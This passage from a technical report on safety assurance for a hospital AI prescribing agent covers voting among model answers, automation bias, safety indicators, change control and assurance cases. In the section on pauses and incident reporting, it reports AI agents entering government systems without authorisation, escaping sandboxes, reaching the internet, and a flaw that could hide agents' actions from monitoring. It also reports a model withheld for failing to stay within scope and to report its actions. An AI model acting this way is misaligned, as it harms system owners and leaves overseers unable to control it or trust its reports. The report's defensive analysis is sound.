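Li and Hai measured that correlation on public benchmarks, and nobody knows whether it holds for prescriptions or for errors as rare as 1%. But their result for repeated use of one model is hard to ignore, because the model's errors were almost identical each time (a median correlation of 1.00) and a vote among three of its answers hardly helped.

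Critical systems often compare versions without voting. Knight and Leveson describe a flap control system on the Airbus A310 that runs two programs and disconnects if their outputs differ by too much. Swedish railways used two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed. In the example with a tenth of failures shared, two models that stop on disagreement would let through a wrong answer at most 0.11% of the time, slightly less often than three that vote. A person would have to handle the roughly 1.8% of cases where the two models disagreed. That share would be higher for prescriptions, because two safe drafts can differ.

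The rule for combining answers should also reflect how harmful each kind of mistake is. In Li and Hai's tests, choosing the number of required approvals on this basis reduced losses by 13% compared with a simple majority. Also accounting for shared errors reduced losses by only another 3%. If a dangerous approval is much worse than a needless rejection, the hospital should require every reviewer to approve.

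### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting among repeated answers from a single model to solve the Towers of Hanoi without an error. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, so a model that made one mistake in 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing.

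Their system, MAKER, worked like this:

1. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and nothing else.
2. The system discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because such answers were more often wrong.
3. It kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
4. It passed the winning move and the new positions to the next call.

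If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

*p*³ / (*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³)

If a model is right 999 times in 1,000, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 1 in 1,000. MAKER used the small model GPT-4.1-mini and solved the puzzle without a mistake.

This worked because the model's errors were mostly random. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But a few moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers affected the number of moves where the first two answers were both wrong more than it affected the average error rate.

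Few real tasks are as easy to check and divide as this puzzle. Every move has one correct answer, a few numbers describe the whole situation, and software can tell whether two answers match. The researchers also supplied the strategy and knew in advance how to divide the task. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to study how far a model could carry out instructions.

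Voting can also reduce accuracy. If a badly worded note leads the model to the right drug only 40% of the time and to the same wrong drug the other 60%, the same voting rule picks the right drug only 23% of the time. The hospital could reasonably use this method to copy a list of medicines from a letter, where there is usually one right answer, but it would be much less useful for choosing a treatment.

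### Looking for common causes

Knight and Leveson observe that hardware engineers create diversity deliberately, by studying how several components could fail together and changing the design to prevent it. The hospital could do the same for its checks.

| Common cause | Checks it can defeat | Way to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| An out-of-date weight | The dose checker, any reviewing model and the pharmacist | Staff weigh the patient again |
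| A false statement in the agent's summary | Any reviewer who reads only the summary | Reviewers work from the original record |
| A misleading note by a doctor | All the models, and perhaps the pharmacist | Someone asks the doctor |
| A wrong limit in a dose table | The checker, and a pharmacist who looks up the same table | The pharmacist uses a different reference |

None of these remedies requires another language model. A conventional dose table works differently from a language model, and a blood test differs from both. A second model that reads the same note is easy to add, but it does almost nothing about three of the four common causes.

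The hospital also shouldn't use a second model to measure the first one's failure rate without checking the second model's judgements. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it makes the same mistake.

### Multiplying human and AI miss rates

People fail for different reasons from machines, so a human reviewer looks like an ideal source of diversity. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, makes this argument about laboratory safety. A benchmark had judged models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that an imperfect assistant can still make people safer. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%, both miss only

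0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6%

This is a fair objection to judging the AI by itself, but the 6% is an assumption. Radpour asserts that an AI adviser's errors are "largely uncorrelated" with human lapses of attention but doesn't measure the correlation. With the same two miss rates, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%, depending on how much the missed hazards overlap.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher stays as careful as before. The outcome depends on how many of the AI's missed hazards the researcher also misses. The results below assume that the researcher acts on every warning from the AI.

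| Share of the AI's misses that the person also misses | Hazards that both miss | Compared with the person alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | Much safer |
| 50% | 15% | Somewhat safer |
| 67% | 20% | The same |
| 90% | 27% | More dangerous |

The last row is possible because people may stop looking for hazards once they expect the AI to find them. Radpour calls errors that become correlated through uncritical trust the most dangerous case, but the 6% figure does not account for them.

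There is some evidence of real gains. Radpour cites a medical study by Liu and colleagues in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a large benefit, although more than half of the errors remained. In the experiment with consultants mentioned earlier, AI help made people worse at tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The two results are compatible because help from an AI that is usually right can raise average performance and still mislead people on the cases it gets wrong, which are where a reviewer matters most.

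### The pharmacist as a component

Engineers would ask how often a sensor fails, and under what conditions, before accepting it. The hospital should ask the same about its pharmacists, using the 1 in 10 figure only as a starting point.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the routine work because people make mistakes, then rely on people to notice when the automation fails. But people are bad at watching for rare failures, and they lose the practice that would help them step in. Bloomfield and Rushby add that people typically either ignore an automated system or trust it completely, a pattern they call automation bias.

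In the same hospital, doctors can tire of the dose checker's false alarms while pharmacists come to trust draft prescriptions that are almost always sound. A pharmacist might catch 9 in 10 errors in a classroom exercise where half the prescriptions are wrong, but far fewer on the ward, where errors are rare.

Reviewers' attention also varies with the time of day. Radpour points out that a researcher who is safe at nine in the morning may be much less so at nine in the evening, and uses a 50% miss rate to illustrate a tired night shift. Staffing matters too, because it limits the time available for each draft. At five minutes each, reviewing a day's 2,740 drafts would take about 28 pharmacists working eight-hour shifts. If the hospital has only ten, each draft gets 1 minute and 45 seconds. A miss rate measured at five minutes per draft is a poor guide to the miss rate at that speed.

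If the hospital can't afford more pharmacists, it can have them review fewer drafts in depth. They might spend five minutes on each draft for high-risk medicines or patients with kidney failure, and less on the rest. For the riskiest drugs, a pharmacist could work out the dose before seeing the agent's figure, which takes longer but prevents a wrong figure from influencing the pharmacist's answer.

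### Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of British Midland Flight 92, a Boeing 737-400, and smoke entered the cabin. The pilots shut down the right engine. They increased power on the damaged left engine, which then failed, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England. Forty-seven people died.

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the mistake to the pilots' experience with earlier 737s. In those aircraft, they say, the cabin air came from the right engine, so smoke in the cabin suggested a fault in that engine. In the new model, the air came from the left engine. The pilots kept to their original explanation even though several instruments correctly showed a problem with the left engine, and passengers and flight attendants had also noticed it.

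The aircraft had plenty of redundancy, with two engines, several instruments and many witnesses, but a single misunderstanding led the crew to shut down the engine that still worked. Another correct instrument might not have changed their minds.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that an automated assistant would have to recognise what the pilots wrongly believed and point them to the evidence against it. Explaining how the assistant reached its conclusion wouldn't be enough.

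A pharmacist can make a similar mistake. Suppose she remembers a patient as a healthy young man with a chest infection, but his kidneys began to fail overnight. The new blood result is on the screen, among 30 normal ones, and she approves the usual dose. Conventional software could compare each result with the previous one and show the change next to the dose, with a message such as "Kidney function has halved since yesterday. Is this dose still right?" The software only has to show the facts that would make an ordinary prescription dangerous, so it can do this without any information about what she believes.

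### The hospital's chain of checks

How many dangerous prescriptions reach patients depends on how well the pharmacists do with the 10 dangerous drafts that the checker passes each year.

| Share of the checker's misses that pharmacists also miss | Dangerous prescriptions that reach patients in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 4 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| All | 10 |

The worse rows are quite plausible. A draft that gets past the checker because its dose looks normal may also look normal to the pharmacist, who knows that the software has passed it.

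The pharmacists' overall miss rate would hardly reveal the problem. Suppose they reviewed all 1,000 dangerous drafts and missed half of the 10 that fooled the checker, but only a tenth of the other 990. They would miss 104, or 10.4%. Auditors would conclude that the pharmacists were performing as expected, even though five times as many patients as planned received a dangerous prescription.

The hospital should therefore test pharmacists on dangerous drafts that the checker has missed. It could mix these into the normal queue, as long as conventional software removes every test draft before it can reach a ward, whatever the pharmacist decides. If pharmacists missed 10 out of 100, their true miss rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, or about 0.5 to 1.8 dangerous prescriptions a year. The test drafts would also make errors less rare, which might keep the pharmacists more alert, but the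 hospital would have to continue the tests to keep that benefit.

Testing both checks together avoids the multiplication. To show with 95% confidence that together they miss no more than 1 in 1,000 dangerous drafts, the hospital needs to test them on 2,995 such drafts, by the same formula as before, and none may get past both. It can't just wait three years for the model to produce these drafts, because it couldn't tell a dangerous draft that both checks missed from a sound one unless somebody already knew it was dangerous.

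With a collection of known dangerous drafts, the test takes fairly little work. The software checks all 2,995 in moments and lets through about 30, so the pharmacists only have to judge those, mixed in with their ordinary work. A pair of checks that let through five in 1,000 dangerous drafts would almost never pass the test.

Assembling the collection is the difficult part. The drafts should contain mistakes the model really makes, in realistic proportions, and experts must agree that each draft is dangerous. If testers invent the mistakes, they will tend to choose ones that are easy to imagine, such as tenfold overdoses. A collection full of such obvious errors would make both checks look better than they are.

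## Watching the system in service and recovering from failures

The hospital's tests measured how well the model, the checker and the pharmacists performed at the time, but any of them can get worse later. The hospital therefore has to keep measuring them in service and decide beforehand what it will do when a measurement is bad.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a quantity measured in service, with a threshold that shows whether a claim in the assurance case still holds. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, require both the threshold and the claim. A camera's 1% miss rate for pedestrians becomes an indicator only once someone has worked out how many misses the car's other sensors can make up for. How smoothly a car corners can be an indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

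Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians. That claim is supported by a lesser one, that the car keeps at least one metre away from them. Cars will break the one-metre rule far more often than they hit anyone, so violations give an early warning. If one car keeps breaking the rule, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably wrong.

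Collisions are a lagging indicator because they record harm that has already happened, while breaches of the one-metre buffer are a leading indicator. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also strongly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with the harm that followed. Developers must record which version of the system each measurement came from and, when they update the software, consider whether the indicators need to change too.

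A good reading on a safety indicator is weaker evidence than a bad one, since a car may keep a metre away from every pedestrian it detects and still hit one it doesn't detect. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose further indicators to measure how well the first ones work, such as a count of losses that no leading indicator warned of.

The hospital might start with these.

| Indicator | Kind | Claim it tests | Threshold |
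|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous prescriptions that reach patients | Lagging | The service lets through no more than one a year | 4 in a year |
| Dangerous drafts that the checker blocks and a pharmacist confirms | Leading | The model writes no more than 1 dangerous draft in 1,000 | 18 in 9,100 drafts |
| Test drafts that pharmacists miss | Leading | Pharmacists miss no more than 1 in 10 of the drafts that fool the checker | 18 in 100 |
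| Weight-based drafts that use a weight more than seven days old | Leading | The system blocks every such draft | 1 |

The first threshold is four because chance alone could easily produce two. A service that averages exactly one dangerous prescription a year has a 26% chance of two or more in any given year, but only a 2% chance of four or more. The drawback is that the higher threshold is very slow to detect a real increase. If the true rate doubled, the hospital would have only a 14% chance of reaching four within a year, even if it found out about every case.

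### A silent update

If the supplier replaces the model without telling anyone, the new version might write 2 dangerous drafts in 1,000 instead of 1. The rule that stops the agent when the checker has blocked 20 of its last 50 drafts won't detect the change, because the share of blocked drafts rises only from 2.10% to 2.19%.

The cheapest indicator is a count of all blocked drafts. In every 10,000 drafts, the checker normally blocks about 210, of which 200 are false alarms. After the update it blocks about 219. A count like this varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly its square root, and engineers often wait for a rise of three standard deviations before they act. If *n* is the number of drafts in tens of thousands, the expected rise reaches that size when

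9.7*n* = 3√(209.7*n*), so *n* ≈ 20

That is 200,000 drafts, or about ten weeks.

The hospital could instead have a pharmacist judge every blocked draft and count only the dangerous ones. The normal count is then about 10 in 10,000, and the update doubles it:

9.9*n* = 3√(9.9*n*), so *n* ≈ 0.91

That is 9,100 drafts, or between three and four days. The update adds the same number of dangerous drafts in both cases, but the false alarms no longer hide them. The hospital has only about an even chance of reaching the threshold within either time. With a threshold of 18 in 9,100 drafts, it would get a false alarm roughly once every two years.

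Detecting the change sooner takes more labour. The checker blocks about 57 drafts a day, so at five minutes each a pharmacist would spend nearly five hours a day judging them, or about 1,750 hours a year, which is one full-time job. Judging a random fifth of them would take an hour a day, but the change would take 17 days to show. Either way, somebody has to judge about 190 blocked drafts before the change shows.

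Reducing false alarms would help more. If the checker flagged only 0.2% of sound drafts, judging every blocked draft would take about 40 minutes a day, and even a plain count of them would show the change in ten days.

Neither count would rise if the new version only chose the wrong drug more often, so the hospital also has to track the pharmacists' rejections, which depend on how alert the pharmacists are.

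### Change control for a bought-in model

It is better to know about an update before it happens. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, which Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) wrote for the US Department of Defense, calls for control over which version runs in each place and for a new assessment at regular intervals, after every major change, and whenever an unexpected risk appears. For the hospital's model, that could mean the following.

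1. A fixed version. The contract names the exact version, and the hospital's software records it with every draft and stops drafting if it changes. In case the supplier alters the model without changing its name, the software also reruns a set of old cases every night and looks for a shift in the answers.
2. Repeat tests. The hospital repeats its 2,995-draft test on the new version before any of that version's drafts reach a ward.
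3. A staged release. The new version takes over a tenth of the drafts for a week, then half for another week, then all of them.
4. A way back. The old version stays available for three months, and staff have practised switching to it.

The staged release protects patients from a very bad version, but a small stage is poor at detecting a slightly worse one. A tenth of the hospital's work is about 1,900 drafts a week, in which the checker would normally catch about two dangerous ones. If the new version were ten times worse, the checker would catch about 19, which would be obvious. If it were twice as bad, the checker would catch about four, but it would catch four or more by chance in about one week in eight even if the new version were no worse. The week at half volume produces about 9,600 drafts, which is enough to detect a doubling.

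The hospital can return to an earlier version only if the supplier still provides it, and the supplier may want to retire old versions. If that version is no longer available, the hospital's only fallback is its outage plan.

The hospital also has to apply these steps to its own changes, such as a new sentence in the agent's instructions or a new dose table. Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests that even repairs that seem urgent need the same care.

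### Reporting and investigation

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a legal and ethical framework in commercial aviation under which airlines and manufacturers promptly report all incidents, and investigators examine them dispassionately. The Federal Aviation Administration then issues airworthiness directives, which require operators to correct a fault or work around it. In extreme cases it grounds the fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX in 2019.

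AI developers have mostly decided for themselves when to report incidents. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching health spending got into an Australian government statistics service and three other government systems. Australian authorities complained that OpenAI took almost three months to tell them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*. During that time, the people who ran those systems couldn't look for damage or warn anyone else.

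OpenAI has since become more open. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. It also let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, whereas an aviation authority would not rely on a manufacturer's word that a flaw had been fixed.

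Industries that rarely have accidents learn a lot from near misses. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide for the chemical industry, lists challenges to protection layers as examples of near misses. By that standard, every dangerous draft the checker blocks is a near miss. The hospital can't investigate 990 of these a year in depth, but it can investigate the nine or so dangerous drafts that get past the checker and would reach a patient if a pharmacist didn't stop them.

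### Repairing faults as they appear

Investigation is worth the effort because people can repair what they find. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, calculated how much safety this can add. Suppose a fleet's software contains *N* dangerous faults. Each failure leads to a successful repair with probability *p*(fix), and turns into an accident with probability *p*(acc). A fault then causes 1/*p*(fix) failures on average before engineers get rid of it. If the fleet stops operating during each repair, the expected number of accidents over its whole life is at most

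*N* × *p*(acc) / *p*(fix)

The failure rate doesn't appear in the formula, because a fault that causes frequent failures simply reaches its repair sooner.

In Bishop's aircraft example, the system has one dangerous fault. Each failure has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a successful repair and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident, so the fleet can expect ten failures and 0.01 accidents before the fault is fixed. If repairs take three months and the aircraft keep flying in the meantime, expected accidents roughly double to 0.021. Averaged over five years of sales, that is about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, which is close to aviation's target even though the tests had supported only 1 failure in 10,000 hours. Without repairs, the rate would be 100 accidents per billion hours.

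Bishop admits that the argument is controversial. Like bootstrapping, it exposes early users to a higher risk, and regulators did not accept such arguments when he wrote. In a later mailing-list message, *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, Bishop (2016) gave three conditions: the wider system has a fallback that prevents disaster, there are relatively few dangerous faults, and engineers usually repair the ones they find.

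The hospital meets the first condition, since its checks stop 999 of every 1,000 dangerous drafts if they fail independently. The second condition is the problem, because the limit given by the formula rises with the number of faults. With 100 faults and a 1-in-10 chance of repair, the limit is one dangerous prescription over the whole life of the service, which would be excellent. With 100,000 rare faults, it is 1,000. At the tolerated rate of one a year, the service would take a thousand years to reach that limit, so the limit adds nothing. The calculation also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, which nobody can promise for a retrained model.

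The hospital can do better by repairing the service around the model. If a pharmacist catches a dangerous pair of drugs, retraining might teach the model about that pair, but a table of drug interactions would handle many such rare faults at once.

To find such repairs, investigators must be able to reconstruct what happened. Bishop suggests that sending more data to an aircraft's flight recorder might prevent accidents more cheaply than searching for the remaining faults. The hospital's equivalent is a log that stores, for each draft, the model version, the instructions, the patient record as the agent read it, and the result of every check.

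### Pauses and a withheld model

Sometimes the right response is to stop. AI developers did this several times in 2026, though none of the cases below was quite equivalent to grounding an aircraft fleet.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. Anthropic announced the same month that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

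OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off the models' internet access and resumed training on 1 October. Attacking the barriers before restarting was good engineering, and the agents' escape showed how much earlier validation had missed. But OpenAI chose the test and judged the result itself, and it spent only 11 days on the search and the repairs.

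In late September, OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards. Nearly two months later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) lists improvements in documents, spreadsheets and efficiency, but gives no result for the behaviour that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1. A hospital considering the new model should ask for that result first.

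These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, so they count in its favour. They were also easier than grounding aircraft, because the pauses stopped training and research, and no customer yet depended on GPT-6.1. Withdrawing a model that thousands of organisations use every day is much harder, and those organisations may not be ready to lose it.

The hospital therefore needs its own power to withdraw the agent. It should name a senior pharmacist who can switch the agent off at any hour without a manager's approval. It should also write down the grounds for switching the agent off and the conditions for switching it on again. Requiring the repaired version to pass the full test and both stages of the release is better than accepting the supplier's word that it is fixed, which would leave the decision to the supplier. The pharmacist also needs the outage plan to be ready.

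### Failures nobody foresaw

The indicators and the outage plan deal with events the hospital has foreseen. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to such events from resilience to unforeseen ones. Engineers can usually provide the first kind with redundancy and fault tolerance. The second kind is much harder to provide and may require spare resources and more varied equipment, which cost money and can make the system less efficient at handling foreseen events.

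For the hospital, spare capacity mostly means people. Having doctors write some prescriptions by hand every week looks like an unnecessary expense while the system is working, but it means they can take over when the system fails, whatever the cause, including one nobody listed in advance.

A backup can also make matters worse by tying systems together. Suppose fifty hospitals share a main supplier and name the same other supplier as their fallback. If the main supplier fails, they all switch at once, the fallback slows down under the load, and its existing customers lose service too. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that mechanisms for resilience should break such tight connections and not add to them.

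### Slow harms

Some harms never produce an incident, such as a gradual rise in prescribing or a gradual loss of doctors' skill. Bloomfield and Rushby compare such chronic harms to climate change, which people find hard to recognise and even harder to act on. Their own examples are larger, such as creeping unemployment and a loss of trust in institutions. They want public bodies and citizens' groups to monitor AI's effects on society as well as its capabilities.

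An ordinary alarm threshold can miss a slow harm. If the number of medicines per patient rises by 0.5% a month, an alarm set for a monthly rise of 2% will never sound, yet after five years patients will be taking 35% more medicines. The hospital should compare each month with a fixed baseline from before the agent arrived. Patients and treatments also change over five years, so it would help to keep one or two wards without the agent for comparison. An annual test in which doctors prescribe unaided would show whether they could still take over in an outage.

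### Where recovery cannot be the plan

Bishop's formula shows why people need to be able to learn from failures without having an accident each time. If there is no fallback, every failure is an accident and *p*(acc) is 1. Even if engineers always repaired a fault after its first failure, there could still be one accident for every fault under the formula.

Society accepts that bargain for some irreversible harms. A death on the road can't be undone, but the harm is limited, and investigators can use what they learn to prevent other deaths. The bargain fails for systems that could cause more damage in a single accident than anyone is willing to accept. For these systems, Bloomfield and Rushby would use resilience methods only for early warning, so that people can impose controls before the system reaches a dangerous stage.

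The hospital has a smaller version of this problem with its patient records, which can't be made secret again once a stranger has copied them. The hospital can reasonably wait for 18 dangerous drafts before concluding that the model has got worse, because the checker has stopped all 18. But it should switch the agent off after a single attempt to send records to an outside address, even if the network blocked the attempt.

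## Writing the assurance case and judging it

The hospital now has test results, two checks on every draft, limits on what the agent can access and a plan for withdrawing it. Before the agent goes live, somebody has to decide whether this is enough to keep dangerous prescriptions to one a year. An assurance case sets out the reasons for believing that it is, in a form that other people can challenge.

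### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model writes no more than 1 dangerous draft in 1,000". Evidence is a test result, an analysis or some other observation. An argument shows why the evidence, or a set of lesser claims, establishes a larger claim. Together they form a tree, with one top claim and evidence at the ends of the branches.

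Free-form arguments are hard to check. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes a stricter method, which Bloomfield and Rushby have continued to develop. The method limits authors to five kinds of step.

| Step | What it does | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Prescribing is safe" becomes a limit of one dangerous prescription a year |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with another that supports it | A claim about the model in service rests on one about the model in a test |
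| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | A claim about the hospital becomes one claim for each ward |
| Calculation | Works out one quantity from others | The yearly total follows from the number of drafts and two rates |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | A test record supports a claim about the test's result |

Each step should be deductive, which means that if the lesser claims are true, the larger one must be true. A side-claim states the condition needed for the larger claim to follow. If the hospital argues ward by ward, the side-claim is that its list includes every ward where the agent is used. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to mark any step that isn't deductive and examine it with special care.

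Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish a measured claim, which describes the evidence, from a useful claim, which says what the evidence means. For example, "Two pharmacists judged 2,995 drafts and found none dangerous" is a measured claim, and "The model writes no more than 1 dangerous draft in 1,000" is the corresponding useful claim. To infer the useful claim from the measured one, the hospital needs a theory, in this case the statistics of random samples, and has to show that the test met the theory's conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI evaluation mostly lacks such theories.

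Reviewers should also ask whether the evidence would look much the same if the claim were false. One measure of this, due to the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [ *P*(evidence, if the claim is true) / *P*(evidence, if the claim is false) ]

Suppose the model's rate of dangerous drafts is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 500, and reviewers think the two equally likely. A test of 2,995 drafts would find no dangerous ones 74% of the time at the lower rate and 0.25% of the time at the higher rate. The ratio is about 300, so after a clean test the reviewers can be 99.7% sure that the lower rate is the true one. Now suppose their only evidence is a report from a red team that found nothing in a week. A red team would find nothing 90% of the time at the lower rate and 60% of the time at the higher rate. The ratio is 1.5, so the reviewers can be only 60% sure of the lower rate.

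### Defeaters

A defeater is a stated doubt about a claim or a step in the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, for example that a bad draft has already harmed a patient. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, for example that the pharmacists who judged the test drafts had read only the agent's summaries.

Authors can argue for or against a defeater as they would for any claim. Before they finish the case, they must refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk. They keep a record of the refuted ones so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer. Authors can also start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it, an approach that Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) discuss in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*.

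Assurance 2.0 requires a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the reviewers' judgement.

### Part of the hospital's case

The hospital's argument might run like this.

| No. | Claim | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No more than one dangerous prescription a year reaches a patient | Claim 2, by concretion |
| 2 | With the present model version, instructions and permitted use, the expected number is at most one in 1,000,000 drafts | Claims 3 to 7, by calculation |
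| 3 | The agent drafts nothing outside the permitted use | Review and tests of the program that filters requests |
| 4 | The model writes at most 1 dangerous draft in 1,000 | Claim 8, by substitution |
| 5 | The checker and the pharmacists together miss at most 1 dangerous draft in 1,000 | Claim 9, by substitution |
| 6 | No draft reaches a ward unless both checks have released that exact text | Claims 10 and 11, by decomposition |
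| 7 | Side-claim: the drafts used to test the checks are like the dangerous drafts the model writes in service | Comparison with drafts that the checks stopped in a trial |
| 8 | Two pharmacists found nothing dangerous in 2,995 drafts for randomly chosen patients | Test record |
| 9 | None of 2,995 known dangerous drafts got past both checks | Test record |
| 10 | The release program never passes a draft that lacks either release | Verified code and 100,000 test releases |
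| 11 | No other route leads from the agent to a ward | A list of every connection, and an attempt to use each one |

The second claim refers to an expected number because a service that averages one dangerous prescription a year will have two or more in some years. The supporting calculation is 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1.

The strongest step divides the routes to a ward into those that go through the release program and those that don't, so the two claims together cover every route. Bloomfield and Rushby note that such arguments from design are generally stronger than arguments from probability. Their example is the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. Pointing out that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material is a better answer than calculating that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the material together in a dangerous way. Similarly, the hospital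 is better off if the agent has no means of releasing a prescription than if it merely hasn't tried to.

The table covers the case where neither test finds a failure, which would be surprising. If the true failure rates exactly match the claimed ones, the hospital has a one in twenty chance of passing each test, and about a one in 400 chance of passing both. It would more typically find about three failures in each test. At 95% confidence, three failures would support a rate of only about 1 in 390 for each test, and the two rates together would allow nearly seven dangerous prescriptions a year. To claim one a year, the hospital needs a model or checks that are clearly better than the target.

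### Three doubts about the case

The first defeater is that pharmacists may miss the same drafts as the checker, which would undermine any case that multiplied their miss rates. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training alone doesn't prevent it. The hospital's case resolves this doubt by relying on the joint test instead of multiplying the rates, so its fifth claim doesn't assume that the two checks fail independently.

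The second doubt is that the supplier may change the model, which would make both test results out of date. If the supplier announces the change, the hospital can answer this doubt completely, because its software stops drafting until the new version has passed the tests. An unannounced change is harder to deal with. If it doubled the rate of dangerous drafts and the hospital took a month to notice, the expected number of dangerous prescriptions would rise by 0.08. The hospital could reasonably accept that as a residual risk, but it should record that a rise in wrong drugs at normal doses might take longer to notice.

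The third doubt is that the collection of known dangerous drafts may leave out kinds of mistake that nobody has noticed. The trial can't settle this, because a dangerous draft that passed both checks would never have entered the comparison. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording such doubts. The hospital might fill it in as follows.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What does the doubt affect? | The seventh claim, that the test drafts are like the real ones |
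| Why does it matter? | If 1 in 500 dangerous drafts is of an unknown kind that both checks always pass, two more dangerous prescriptions a year reach patients |
| Who examined it? | A pharmacist and a statistician who didn't build the agent |
| When does it arise? | From the first day, and again after every change of model |
| Where does it apply? | Any draft, but especially unusual combinations of illnesses and medicines |
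| How will the hospital respond? | Experts compare 300 released prescriptions a month with the full patient record |
| What risk remains? | In a year, the experts have less than a 1% chance of finding one of the two |

Assurance 2.0 accepts only negligible residual risks. By that standard, the case is unfinished, because two extra prescriptions a year would bring the total to three times the hospital's limit. The hospital could narrow the permitted use or add a different kind of check. Otherwise, the people who approve the agent should see this figure and decide whether to accept it.

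### How sure the reviewers can be

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, judge a case by its logic, the probability that it is right, how it stands up to challenge, and the risks that remain. A simple, cautious way to estimate the probability is to add up the doubts. Suppose reviewers have a 5% doubt about the model's rate, 5% about the two checks, 1% each about the request filter, the release program and other routes to the ward, and 10% about whether the test drafts are realistic. The chance that at least one of these claims is false can't exceed the total, 23%, however the doubts are related. The reviewers can therefore be at least 77% confident in the calculation. They can also see that better test drafts would help more than further work on the release program.

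Bloomfield and Rushby call such methods fairly weak and use them mainly to match effort to risk. They recommend judging the decision as well as the system, by asking how much harm a wrong decision could do before anyone noticed. A confidence of 77% may be too low to run the service across the hospital for a full year but high enough for 20,000 drafts on two wards. Even if the service were ten times worse than claimed, the expected number of dangerous prescriptions from those drafts would be 0.2.

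Ward staff are unlikely to read the whole tree. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to write a short "sentencing statement" for them, explaining why the system should be safe, where staff may use it and what they must do to keep it safe.

### Common faults in a case

Reviewers could start with these.

| Fault | How it might look | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary around the model | The top claim is about the model's accuracy | A claim about patients, with staff, records and updates inside the boundary |
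| Red-teaming as proof of absence | "Experts attacked the agent for a month and couldn't make it leak a record" | An estimate of how often the same experts would miss a real weakness |
| Evidence from an older version | The test record names last year's model or different instructions | A version number on every result that matches the system about to go live |
| Assumed independence | The author multiplies two miss rates | A joint test, or a calculation that allows for shared failures |
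| Confirmation bias | The authors thought of every defeater themselves and refuted them all | A counter-case by people who doubt that the agent is safe |

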